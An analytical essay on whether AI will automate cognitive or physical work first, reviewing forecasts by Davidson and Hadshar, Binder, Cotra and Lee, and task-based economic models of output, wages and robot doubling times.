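Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could multiply physical output by about ten. In the summary of an online version of their work, they say this could happen "within a few years". They multiply three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for a larger manual workforce. This gives 12, which they round down to 10.

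The factor for more productive workers has the best evidence. In a study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average output. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times for such a worker. Doubling output would therefore mean making the average worker slightly more productive than almost anyone in these studies. AI could tell a novice welder exactly where to point the torch, but the welder would still need practice to develop a steady hand.

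For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use studies of how much productivity varies between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as average. They use two standard deviations here instead of three because better planning would not quickly replace old equipment. Even so, the best firms may owe part of their lead to better machines. These firms may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying this factor by the previous one counts some of the same advantage twice.

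Davidson and Hadshar give no source for the factor for a larger workforce, saying only that it "could easily be another 2X". Doubling the number of workers would not double output if they had to share the same machines. Under a common rough assumption in economics, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the workers would multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

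Multiplying 1.6 for workers, 1.7 for firms and 1.5 for the larger workforce gives about 4. The tenfold figure is little more than a guess, but the idea of a stage of AI-directed labour does not depend on it, because a fourfold rise in physical output would still be extraordinary.

### How much industrial work needs hands?

Davidson and Hadshar leave open how much robots would have to improve. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck. He assumes no new technology apart from AGI itself and asks whether existing kinds of machine could do the work.

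Binder listed the tasks in an industrial economy that only reproduces itself. He started from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He then replaced human labour with robots and computer chips and calculated which industries such an economy would need. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominated the result. Waiters, doctors and lawyers were absent because building more robots doesn't require their work.

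He then divided the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, the database behind Frey and Osborne's ratings, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary after automation, or possible remotely | just over half | nothing, or AI on a computer |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | about 6% | sensors and AI control |
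| Perception, such as reading instruments and inspecting parts | about 8% | fixed sensors, or drones and walking robots that carry them |
| Manual work | about 33% | robots with arms or special tools |

Half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair makes up only about 6% of all the work in the inventory, but it includes some of the hardest tasks.

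Factories should be the easiest places to automate because their surroundings are controlled. Industrial arms already move with more force and precision than people, but engineers have to plan every motion in advance, and installing an arm can cost several times as much as buying it. An intelligent controller could plan the motions itself and deal with the occasional misplaced part. Binder found one clear exception in the assembly of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through cars and other machines. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because cables bend unpredictably.

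In construction, machines already do most of the heavy lifting and digging, but people still lay and join pipes, tie steel reinforcement and bolt beams together. No general-purpose robot for these jobs is on sale, which Binder attributes to the lack of a controller capable enough to make one worth building. He may be right, but he did not grade the tasks individually, and he relies on a general impression that the work is coarse enough for machines.

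Repair is harder because every fault is different and the broken part is often difficult to reach. Binder is least confident about work that people do by touch, such as fastening a connector they can't see behind a metal flange. Engineers could avoid some of this work by swapping out the entire module and repairing it on a bench, or by designing new equipment that robots can repair. Binder guesses that if people had to automate everything with today's technology, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks.

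The percentages are approximate because Binder used his own judgment to classify the tasks. He also divided the manual work by occupation, so all of a factory worker's time counts as factory work, even if some of it is spent repairing machines. The shares might be quite different in industries that serve consumers, such as farming or furniture-making. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on a discussion forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

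Physical industries cannot be fully automated until AI has also taken over a good deal of cognitive work. Running a plant involves a lot of data collection, paperwork and coordination, so a company that bought excellent robots but had no AI for this work would still need many employees. However, much of this work is routine and might not require AGI.

### Could an AGI run the robots?

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they also build underwater structures and perform surgery remotely. These examples show that a machine can do skilled physical work if its controller is good enough.

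Remote jobs also demand many of the skills a controller needs. A mechanical engineer has to predict how objects will behave, and an animator has to understand movement. Binder thinks an AI system able to do every remote job would have mastered spatial reasoning, real-time control and continual learning. It could learn to use a new machine much as a person does, becoming passable within hours and proficient within months.

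Part of this is true by definition if remote work includes steering machines over a video link. Binder accepts that the definition could exclude such tasks, but he doubts that developers would end up with AI that could do all other remote work but couldn't learn to operate machines. His view is plausible, but AI can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Language models, for example, write fluently but play simple video games slowly.

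A large model may respond too slowly to control a robot, which must tighten its grip as soon as a glass starts to slip. Binder proposes combining a large model that decides what to do with a faster controller that directs the movement. He also points out that a grasp lasts only a second or two, so robots could practise vast numbers of them in reality or in a simulator.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he argues that human hands combine precise movement with many touch sensors, and that people can work for decades in a wide range of conditions. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth buying, however capable its controller. Binder replies to doubts about hands by pointing to people who farm and weld with hook prostheses, which have two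 rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This shows how much intelligence can achieve with limited hands, but it doesn't answer Lee's point about durability.

The rarity of remote-controlled robots in ordinary jobs also counts against Binder's argument. If existing robots lacked only control, a warehouse in a rich country could hire people in poorer countries to steer them. Binder says that remote control is clumsy and has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. AI could avoid the clumsiness if the cause is a poor headset or a delayed video link, but not if the cause is that the robot's hand has no sense of touch.

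### Could narrower AI run them first?

Binder argues that the main thing existing machines lack is control. One reader of his analysis objected that, if he is right, AI well short of AGI might be able to supply it, and gave simulators as an example. Robots cannot learn many manual tasks in simulation because the simulated physics is too inaccurate. Improving it mostly takes programming and knowledge of physics, and AI with very uneven abilities could help with both long before it could do every remote job. Accurate simulations would then produce abundant training data for the robots that already exist.

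*Myth* (2026), by RethinkX, the think tank that forecast the rapid spread of robotaxis, makes a broader version of the same case. It argues that a collection of narrower systems could automate the economy by doing the specific tasks that make up each job, without any single machine having every human ability. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, but RethinkX also concludes that people who wait for AGI will badly misjudge how close the disruption of labour is.

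These arguments are the strongest reply to the cognitive-first account, and some of Binder's own examples support them. Driverless taxis, mining lorries and excavators already work without AGI. He answers that their software is expensive and that they operate only under limited conditions. Waymo, for instance, has to map each new city and adapt its robotaxi software to it. AGI would make such work unnecessary. But Binder accepts that robots can spread before AGI. If AGI arrived in 2036, he thinks millions of robots could already be in use and factories could be substantially more automated than today.

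The simulator argument does not fully support the physical-first order either, because some cognitive work still comes first. In this argument, AI first helps with programming and physics, which leads to better robots, and AGI comes later.

To help decide whether robots need AGI, a skilled person could operate a robot through good remote controls for several months. If the robot worked at a commercial speed and seldom broke down, this would show that its body was good enough. If it did badly, the result would be harder to interpret, because the remote controls might be at fault.

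The other experiment would test a controller trained specifically for robots. Engineers would install it on the same machine at a series of unfamiliar sites and record how much work each installation took and how often people had to step in. If both numbers fell close to zero while AI still could not do most remote jobs, narrower AI would be enough. If engineers still spent months on every site and progress came only from adding much more general AI, the evidence would favour the cognitive-first account.

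The answer may well differ by type of work. Driving a lorry around a mine or moving parts between fixed stations involves fairly predictable problems, so a specialised controller could do much of the work. A repair begins with working out what is wrong, which is closer to the general reasoning that AGI would provide. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks.

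### From AI research to AI production

Cotra has proposed milestones that can apply to both research and industry. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector if all the people left, and compares this with what would happen if all the machines disappeared.

- **Adequacy:** Without people, output falls by less than 100%. The machines can at least limp along by themselves.
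- **Parity:** Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** Output would rise if the people left, because they only get in the way.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Cotra thinks that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but by 100% without people, because nobody would drive the tractors. The two losses can total more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person can no longer improve on a good computer's choice of move.

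Cotra applies these milestones first to AI research and then to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their equipment and the power plants that supply them. In 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and the control of robots, from far less data than current AI needs. After that, progress in AI production would mainly require making enough robots and other machines and putting AI in charge of them.

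This sequence depends heavily on the claim that AI will learn from less data. The shortage of robot data is one of the main reasons for expecting physical work to be automated later, and Cotra expects automated research to overcome it. If AI researchers improved AI's programming and mathematics much more than its ability to learn from physical experience, the gap between automating research and automating production could be long. Adequacy would also be hard to observe, because no company would hand its research over to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it.

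A related milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain themselves and increase in number without human help. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible within five to ten years. In Cotra and Lee, she puts the chance that it arrives within ten years above 50%, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10% and gives a median estimate of 50 years.

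Lee and Cotra disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings keep each machine working would be gone. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because doing so would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

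Her ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate software and physical production in parallel, though she expects AI research to reach each milestone first.

### When AI progress depends on factories

How much physical automation comes before AGI also depends on whether AI can keep improving without more chips. Planned Obsolescence contrasts two views of what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028. Cotra measures the speed of take-off by how many years of physical technology progress at the old human pace would then happen in one calendar year.

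On the fast view, automated AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology improves little. The new AI then achieves centuries of technological progress in months or less. On the slower view, AI speeds up its own improvement only once machines have also automated the physical side of AI production. Take-off is then more gradual, and the physical world changes visibly before AI can do all the work of a scientist. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years after AI automates science.

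*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, takes the fast view. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI coding agents greatly accelerate AI research in 2027, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and machines have automated most of the economy by about 2029.

In the *AI 2027* ending where the race between America and China continues, both countries set up special economic zones for new factories in 2028. Displaced workers move there for high pay, and a superintelligent AI instructs them in every detail of construction through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario compresses Davidson and Hadshar's stage of AI-directed labour into months. It illustrates how the stages could fit together but is not evidence that they will, and its speed depends on a superintelligence designing and managing the factories.

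The slower view lies between the physical-first and cognitive-first accounts. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computers. More chips would require more chip factories and power stations. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes a similar view to sceptical futurists. In their account, AI becomes a little more intelligent, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the results to become more intelligent still. Factory construction and regulation slow each round, so the take-off lasts decades.

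On this view, some physical industry must be automated before AI can do all scientific work, but it could be one that most people wouldn't notice. Chip factories and power stations could change a great deal while farms and building sites stayed much the same. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a scenario with more visible automation, in which, between 2028 and 2030, household robots become about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's taxis were in 2025.

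Lee doubts that automation would speed up chip production much. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with faults. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and automation could help it open new factories without first finding thousands of experienced workers.

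## Economic models of partial and full automation

Any staged account of take-off has a middle period in which machines do some of an economy's work and people do the rest. Economists study such periods with task-based models, in which output depends on many tasks and machines can take over some of them. They use these models to calculate how automation affects production and wages.

### A worked example of a bottleneck

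A bottleneck task is one that still needs people and so limits how much automating other tasks can raise output. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, producers use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. If σ is 0, they must combine tasks in fixed proportions, like one engine per car. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. Economists describe this case as one of "weak links".

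The usual formula for output *Y* is:

Y = (Σ sᵢ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *sᵢ* is task *i*'s share of all tasks and *yᵢ* is how much of it gets done. With σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / Σ(sᵢ/yᵢ), which also gives a car's average speed over a journey from its speed on each stretch of road.

Suppose people do one unit of every task, so that output is 1. Machines then start doing 60% of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while the workers on the other tasks continue as before. Output rises to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Similarly, a driver who could cover 60% of a route instantly would still need 40% of the original time. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 2.5 times as much labour, and output rises to 2.5/0.4, or 6.25.

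The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 98 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit.

This calculation gives the same result whether or not the remaining 40% of tasks are physical. In an economy of 60% office work and 40% physical work, with σ = 0.5 and displaced workers left idle, automating the office work first would multiply output by 2.5, while automating the physical work first would multiply it by only 1.7, because office work is the larger share. If the shares were reversed, the results would be too. Even with equal shares, the order could matter if one group of displaced workers could switch to the other kind of work more easily. An accountant might learn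 to work on a building site more quickly than a bricklayer could learn to audit a bank, although an older accountant might not.

The example also shows why early growth is a poor guide to later growth. With idle displaced workers, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%, but going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Whichever sector was automated last would therefore appear to have the greatest effect.

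### When machines are scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give their model a limited stock of capital because real machines cost money and are limited in number. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, so their definition includes physical work.

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines become able to do the simple ones first. They prefer to measure complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do the task. This order doesn't depend on whether the work is cognitive or physical. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot. Their baseline model concentrates on cognitive tasks, and an extension explicitly covers both kinds. They argue that computation greatly constrains physical automation too, and cite Moravec's paradox. But computation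 is an incomplete measure of difficulty, as Moravec's failed timeline predictions showed.

Limited capital reduces the gain from automation. In the example above, with displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, Korinek and Suh's formula for output becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.36/K + 0.16)

*K* is capital per worker, in units that can each do as much of an automated task as one person. If *K* is unlimited, output is 6.25, as before. With 10 units per worker it is 5.1, and with 1.5 units it is 2.5.

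Wages also depend on capital. Workers earn more than machines only while the share of tasks that machines can do is below K/(1 + K), where K is capital per worker. With 10 units of capital per worker, this threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Above it, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people return to automated tasks and everyone earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, with this much capital and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. From about 83% of tasks onward, they fall by roughly 85%. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still need people, which supports the claim that upheaval could come before AGI in Korinek and Suh's sense.

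They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

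Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual. In the baseline AGI scenario, it eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years.

The bout of automation scenario is the closest to a cognitive-first account, and Korinek and Suh give the rapid automation of cognitive jobs as a possible cause. Wages recover because the economy gradually builds up enough capital to make labour scarce again in the tasks that machines can't do. If those tasks were mostly physical, the recovery would resemble Davidson and Hadshar's stage of AI-directed labour, with former office workers in demand on building sites. The nine-year wait for wages to recover depends on the model's assumptions about saving and could be quite different in reality.

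### Models that leave out the order

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has built a more detailed simulation called *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks and do them more efficiently. This raises output, some of which is reinvested, but building new capital very quickly costs extra.

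Under the model's two extreme assumptions, displaced workers either all move smoothly to tasks that machines can't yet do or all leave the labour force for good. The worked example gives 6.25 under the first assumption and 2.5 under the second. The real outcome is presumably somewhere in between.

*GATE* does not distinguish cognitive from manual tasks, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations, so it cannot show whether offices or factories are automated first. Tasks in the model differ only in how much compute AI needs to do them, and users of the simulation can change how much compute full automation requires.

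Davidson's 2023 model, which measures take-off by the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, works in a similar way. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post based on an academic paper, modifies this model so that automation stops for ever once machines do a certain share of tasks. World output still grows very fast for a while:

| Maximum share of tasks automated | Peak annual growth | Period of growth above 10% a year |
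|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037, without end |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

The result for 60% is roughly what the worked example suggests. A 6.25-fold rise in output over ten years is growth of 20% a year. After that, the tasks still done by people limit growth.

The post also models a long tail of tasks, possibly including robotics, that AI can eventually do but only with far more computing power. If 30% of tasks need a million times more training compute than the others, growth peaks at 35% a year, and full automation comes 12 years after growth first exceeds 10%. If half of all tasks need a billion times more, the gap is 41 years. Cognitive automation could therefore cause explosive growth decades before physical work is fully automated. There is little reason to trust the exact peaks, however, because growth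 sometimes peaks higher when more tasks are in the tail, and the post does not explain why.

The years in the table follow from assumptions about how much compute automation needs and how fast compute grows, so none of these models predicts when automation will happen. Korinek and Suh took their figures of 5 and 20 years from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about when AGI might arrive.

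### Can remote work replace physical work?

A cognitive-first take-off depends most on how easily remote work can replace on-site work, which a model with a single elasticity of substitution for all tasks cannot isolate. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* discusses an argument that if the elasticity between remote and on-site work is well above 1, a huge supply of remote labour could increase total output enormously even without robots.

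The comment changes one assumption by dividing production between two kinds of firm that use different mixtures of remote and on-site work. The elasticity for the whole economy is then a weighted average of several component elasticities, and the weights shift as remote labour becomes more plentiful. The average can start high and fall below 1, at which point growth slows sharply.

Cognitive work can plausibly replace some physical work. Video calls can replace many business trips, for example, and better engineering can reduce the number of repairs. Once firms have made the easy changes, they are left with work like plumbing and bricklaying, which advice alone cannot do. If this is right, a cognitive-first take-off could begin quickly and then stall until capable robots were available. Past data cannot show how soon the stall would come, because remote labour has never been nearly free.

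### How fast can machines build more machines?

Input-output analysis is better suited to questions about factories. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. To calculate growth, economists combine input-output tables, like those behind Binder's task inventory, with tables of the buildings and equipment each industry needs. If every industry grows at the same rate and the economy reinvests everything it makes, then:

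x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

In this equation, *x* is output, *A* is the materials and services used up per unit of output, *B* is the capital stock needed per unit of annual output, *d* is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and *g* is the growth rate. The equation means that output must cover the inputs used up in production, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital for growth.

Take an economy with a single industry, where A = 0.5, B = 0.6 and d = 0.1. For each unit of output:

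1 = 0.5 + (g + 0.1) × 0.6

Solving this gives *g* = 0.73 a year. Output that grows continuously at this rate doubles in (ln 2)/0.73 = 0.95 years, or about 11 months. If production needed twice as much capital, *g* would be 0.32 and doubling would take 26 months.

The equation has no term for workers because it assumes machines have replaced them and counts robots and computer chips as capital. Today a country that built factories this quickly would have nobody to staff them. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces old capital.

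With many industries, *x* becomes a list of outputs and *A* and *B* become large tables. The solution gives both the fastest growth rate that all the industries can sustain together and the mix of industries that achieves it.

### Binder's results

Binder solved this problem using 2017 American tables covering 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

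His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 sectors and adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time at today's plant hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
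| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The day-and-night column allows for maintenance and other normal stoppages. Consumption makes the largest difference, and its size depends on a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Binder's figure of 20 months seems optimistic by comparison. It is close to the result of halving the growth rate in the second row, before adding delays or more expensive resources.

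The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years with plants running the same hours as today. Buildings, machinery and metals make up much more of the total than robots and computing do.

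The cost of computing is more uncertain. The series relies on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. Binder acknowledged in a reply to a reader that costs a thousand times higher could seriously slow growth, but he doubted they would stay that high for long.

He also assumes that factories keep using methods designed for people and that technology never improves, which probably makes his estimate of growth too low. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out in its third part that a mining company without human workers would not need to buy lunches, build offices for managers or put cabs in its vehicles.

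In this model, unlike the simple example, the order of automation matters a lot. Construction rises from 4.7% of the present American economy to 19.5% of the fastest-growing one, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. If physical automation began with passenger transport and farming, it would do little for these industries, so it could continue for years without starting an industrial explosion. If it began with construction, metals and machine-making, it might start one before AGI, but only if narrower AI could also do the planning and repair work in those industries.

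### Starting from today's economy

An economy would need time to reach this mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's American economy, starting when machines can do all the work. It holds people's consumption at its present level and uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a measure of the economy's size. Utilities are slow to expand because they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

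At today's plant hours, utilities' output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. If plants run day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. Adding a half-year construction delay and limiting investment to half of output brings the first doubling back to 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

If total output followed this path, the take-off would be slow by Christiano's definition, because output would double over four years well before it doubled within a single year. Even these estimates assume that a planner directs every industry towards growth from the first day. Real investors would take time to recognise the opportunity and would sometimes build the wrong things. But companies might have automated a good deal before AGI arrived, which would shorten the transition.

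Manual workers could also do well at the start of the boom. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods to rise before they fall. He thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts.

### How quickly could robots double?

Davidson and Hadshar made two simpler estimates of how quickly robots and other automated machines could double in number. They assumed today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

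Their first method compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes in a year. A $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of new equipment a year would take two years to reproduce itself. For the whole of American manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of value produced from $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts private productive capital in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must own more than one five-thousandth of that. The slip does not affect the answer, since 5.4/2.6 is about two years in either case. (Their summary table also prints the ratios for both methods upside down, but the worked examples use them correctly.)

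They then shorten their estimate from two years to one year or less, mainly because superhuman AI might make factories two to four times as productive. Binder's main calculation reaches about a year without any such improvement because he tracks each industry separately and lets the economy concentrate on the ones that matter most for growth.

The second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and twice as productively, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, so they lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it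 to about a year or less, reasoning that AI would also replace the people who design and manage production.

Their conclusions about how long doubling might take are not entirely consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", but one appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for the first doublings, because growth starts slowly in Binder's transition model. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand, but a single product can grow quickly by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

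Epoch AI's study of humanoid robot parts, which Binder's series cites, found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot. Epoch AI also judged that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

The agreement between Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both estimates also use American data on capital and output, so any error in the data would affect both.

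Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Across the economy, costs have halved for about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern and began by doubling once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so something would have to slow the growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the limit from animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which they take as a sign that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is limited because flies and rats, like bacteria, do not build machines.

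### Tasks that machines cannot do

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticises forecasts of explosive growth in *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. It traces several of them to the "AK" model, in which output is proportional to capital. In ordinary growth models, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there are fewer workers to use it. The AK model has no such diminishing returns.

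This criticism is directed at the right assumption, but the assumption has a basis in Korinek and Suh's model, where output becomes proportional to the total of capital and labour once machines can do nearly everything. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will be able to do all the necessary work.

Binder argues that a few unautomated tasks would not matter much. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions and people still had to do one in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran out. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by then.

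His ceiling depends on every displaced worker being able to do the remaining task. If the task were repairing machines in awkward places, many people might not learn it well or might live too far away. If only a quarter of displaced workers could do it, the workforce for that task would grow from 5% of all workers to about 29%, and the ceiling would fall to just under sixfold. That is still enormous growth, but only two and a half doublings. The remaining task would limit growth much sooner, perhaps before anyone had found a way to automate it.

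### Energy, materials and chips

Minerals seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. According to Binder's series, an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore so poor that each tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

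Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder's series therefore also models economies that run entirely on electricity. With plants working day and night and no construction delays, doubling takes about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar power and batteries, compared with 0.9 years using fossil fuels at today's costs. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

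Korinek and Suh show how a fixed resource could stop growth in the long run. In one version of their model, land or minerals have a 10% weight in production, so doubling everything else raises output by only 87%. The loss is small at first but builds up with every doubling until the economy stagnates. This is compatible with Binder's results, which concern the first several doublings.

Computer chips could be a more immediate limit. A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck because chip-making is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips were a small part of the capital needed and that the economy could compensate for long delays by expanding the industry early. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that the problem might be hidden in his tables because they count chips within a larger sector. The question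 remains open because a small sector can still hold back the rest of the economy if nothing can replace its product.

### Regulation and demand

Governments could ban the automation of some tasks that machines can do. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives the example of DoNotPay, a start-up that planned to have GPT-4 feed live instructions to a lawyer in court. Several state bar associations threatened the company with criminal charges. In the models, a banned task has the same effect as one that machines cannot do.

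Binder accepts that regulation would slow automation but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Competition would also encourage high investment. Suppose two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half. After two years, the first would produce about twice as much as the second.

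The incentive is real, but one country's permission may not be enough. A small country that welcomed robots would still need machine tools, chips and raw materials, and the countries that supplied them might restrict exports. Building a complete industrial economy from nothing would also take much longer than expanding an existing one. Binder's argument is therefore more convincing for the United States or China than for a small state.

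A different objection is that people may not want so many goods. One reader of the series asked who would keep buying cars if output doubled so often. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double a little over three times before meeting this demand, and more if people want larger houses or round-the-clock personal care. Further growth would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or building in space.

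People might also want the additional goods but be unable to pay for them. If wages had collapsed by then, as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, most people could buy the goods only if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them.

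## Robot experiments compared with tests of cognitive work

Economic models take the order of automation as an input. Tests of robots and of AI systems working on computers can measure part of that order, because they record what machines can do regardless of demand. So far, machines have done better at cognitive work than at physical work in these tests. AI systems can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours, while robots often fail at chores that take a person a few seconds or minutes. It is less clear which kind of ability is improving faster.

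### How a robot learns a task

A robot foundation model is a neural network, trained on many robots and tasks, that controls a robot using camera images and instructions. Many are vision-language-action models, which engineers build by taking a network already trained on text and pictures and training it to produce movements instead of words. The earlier training gives the network some information about objects such as teapots before it is trained to pour from one.

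In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method for teaching robots to copy human movements. An operator steers the robot, either with a virtual-reality headset or by moving a second copy of its arms, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the operator.

A robot trained by imitation can make a small error that leaves it in a position no operator demonstrated, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Reinforcement learning lets the robot practise and makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to success. The San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence added this step in its π*0.6 model in November 2025 to raise the success rate and the amount of work done.

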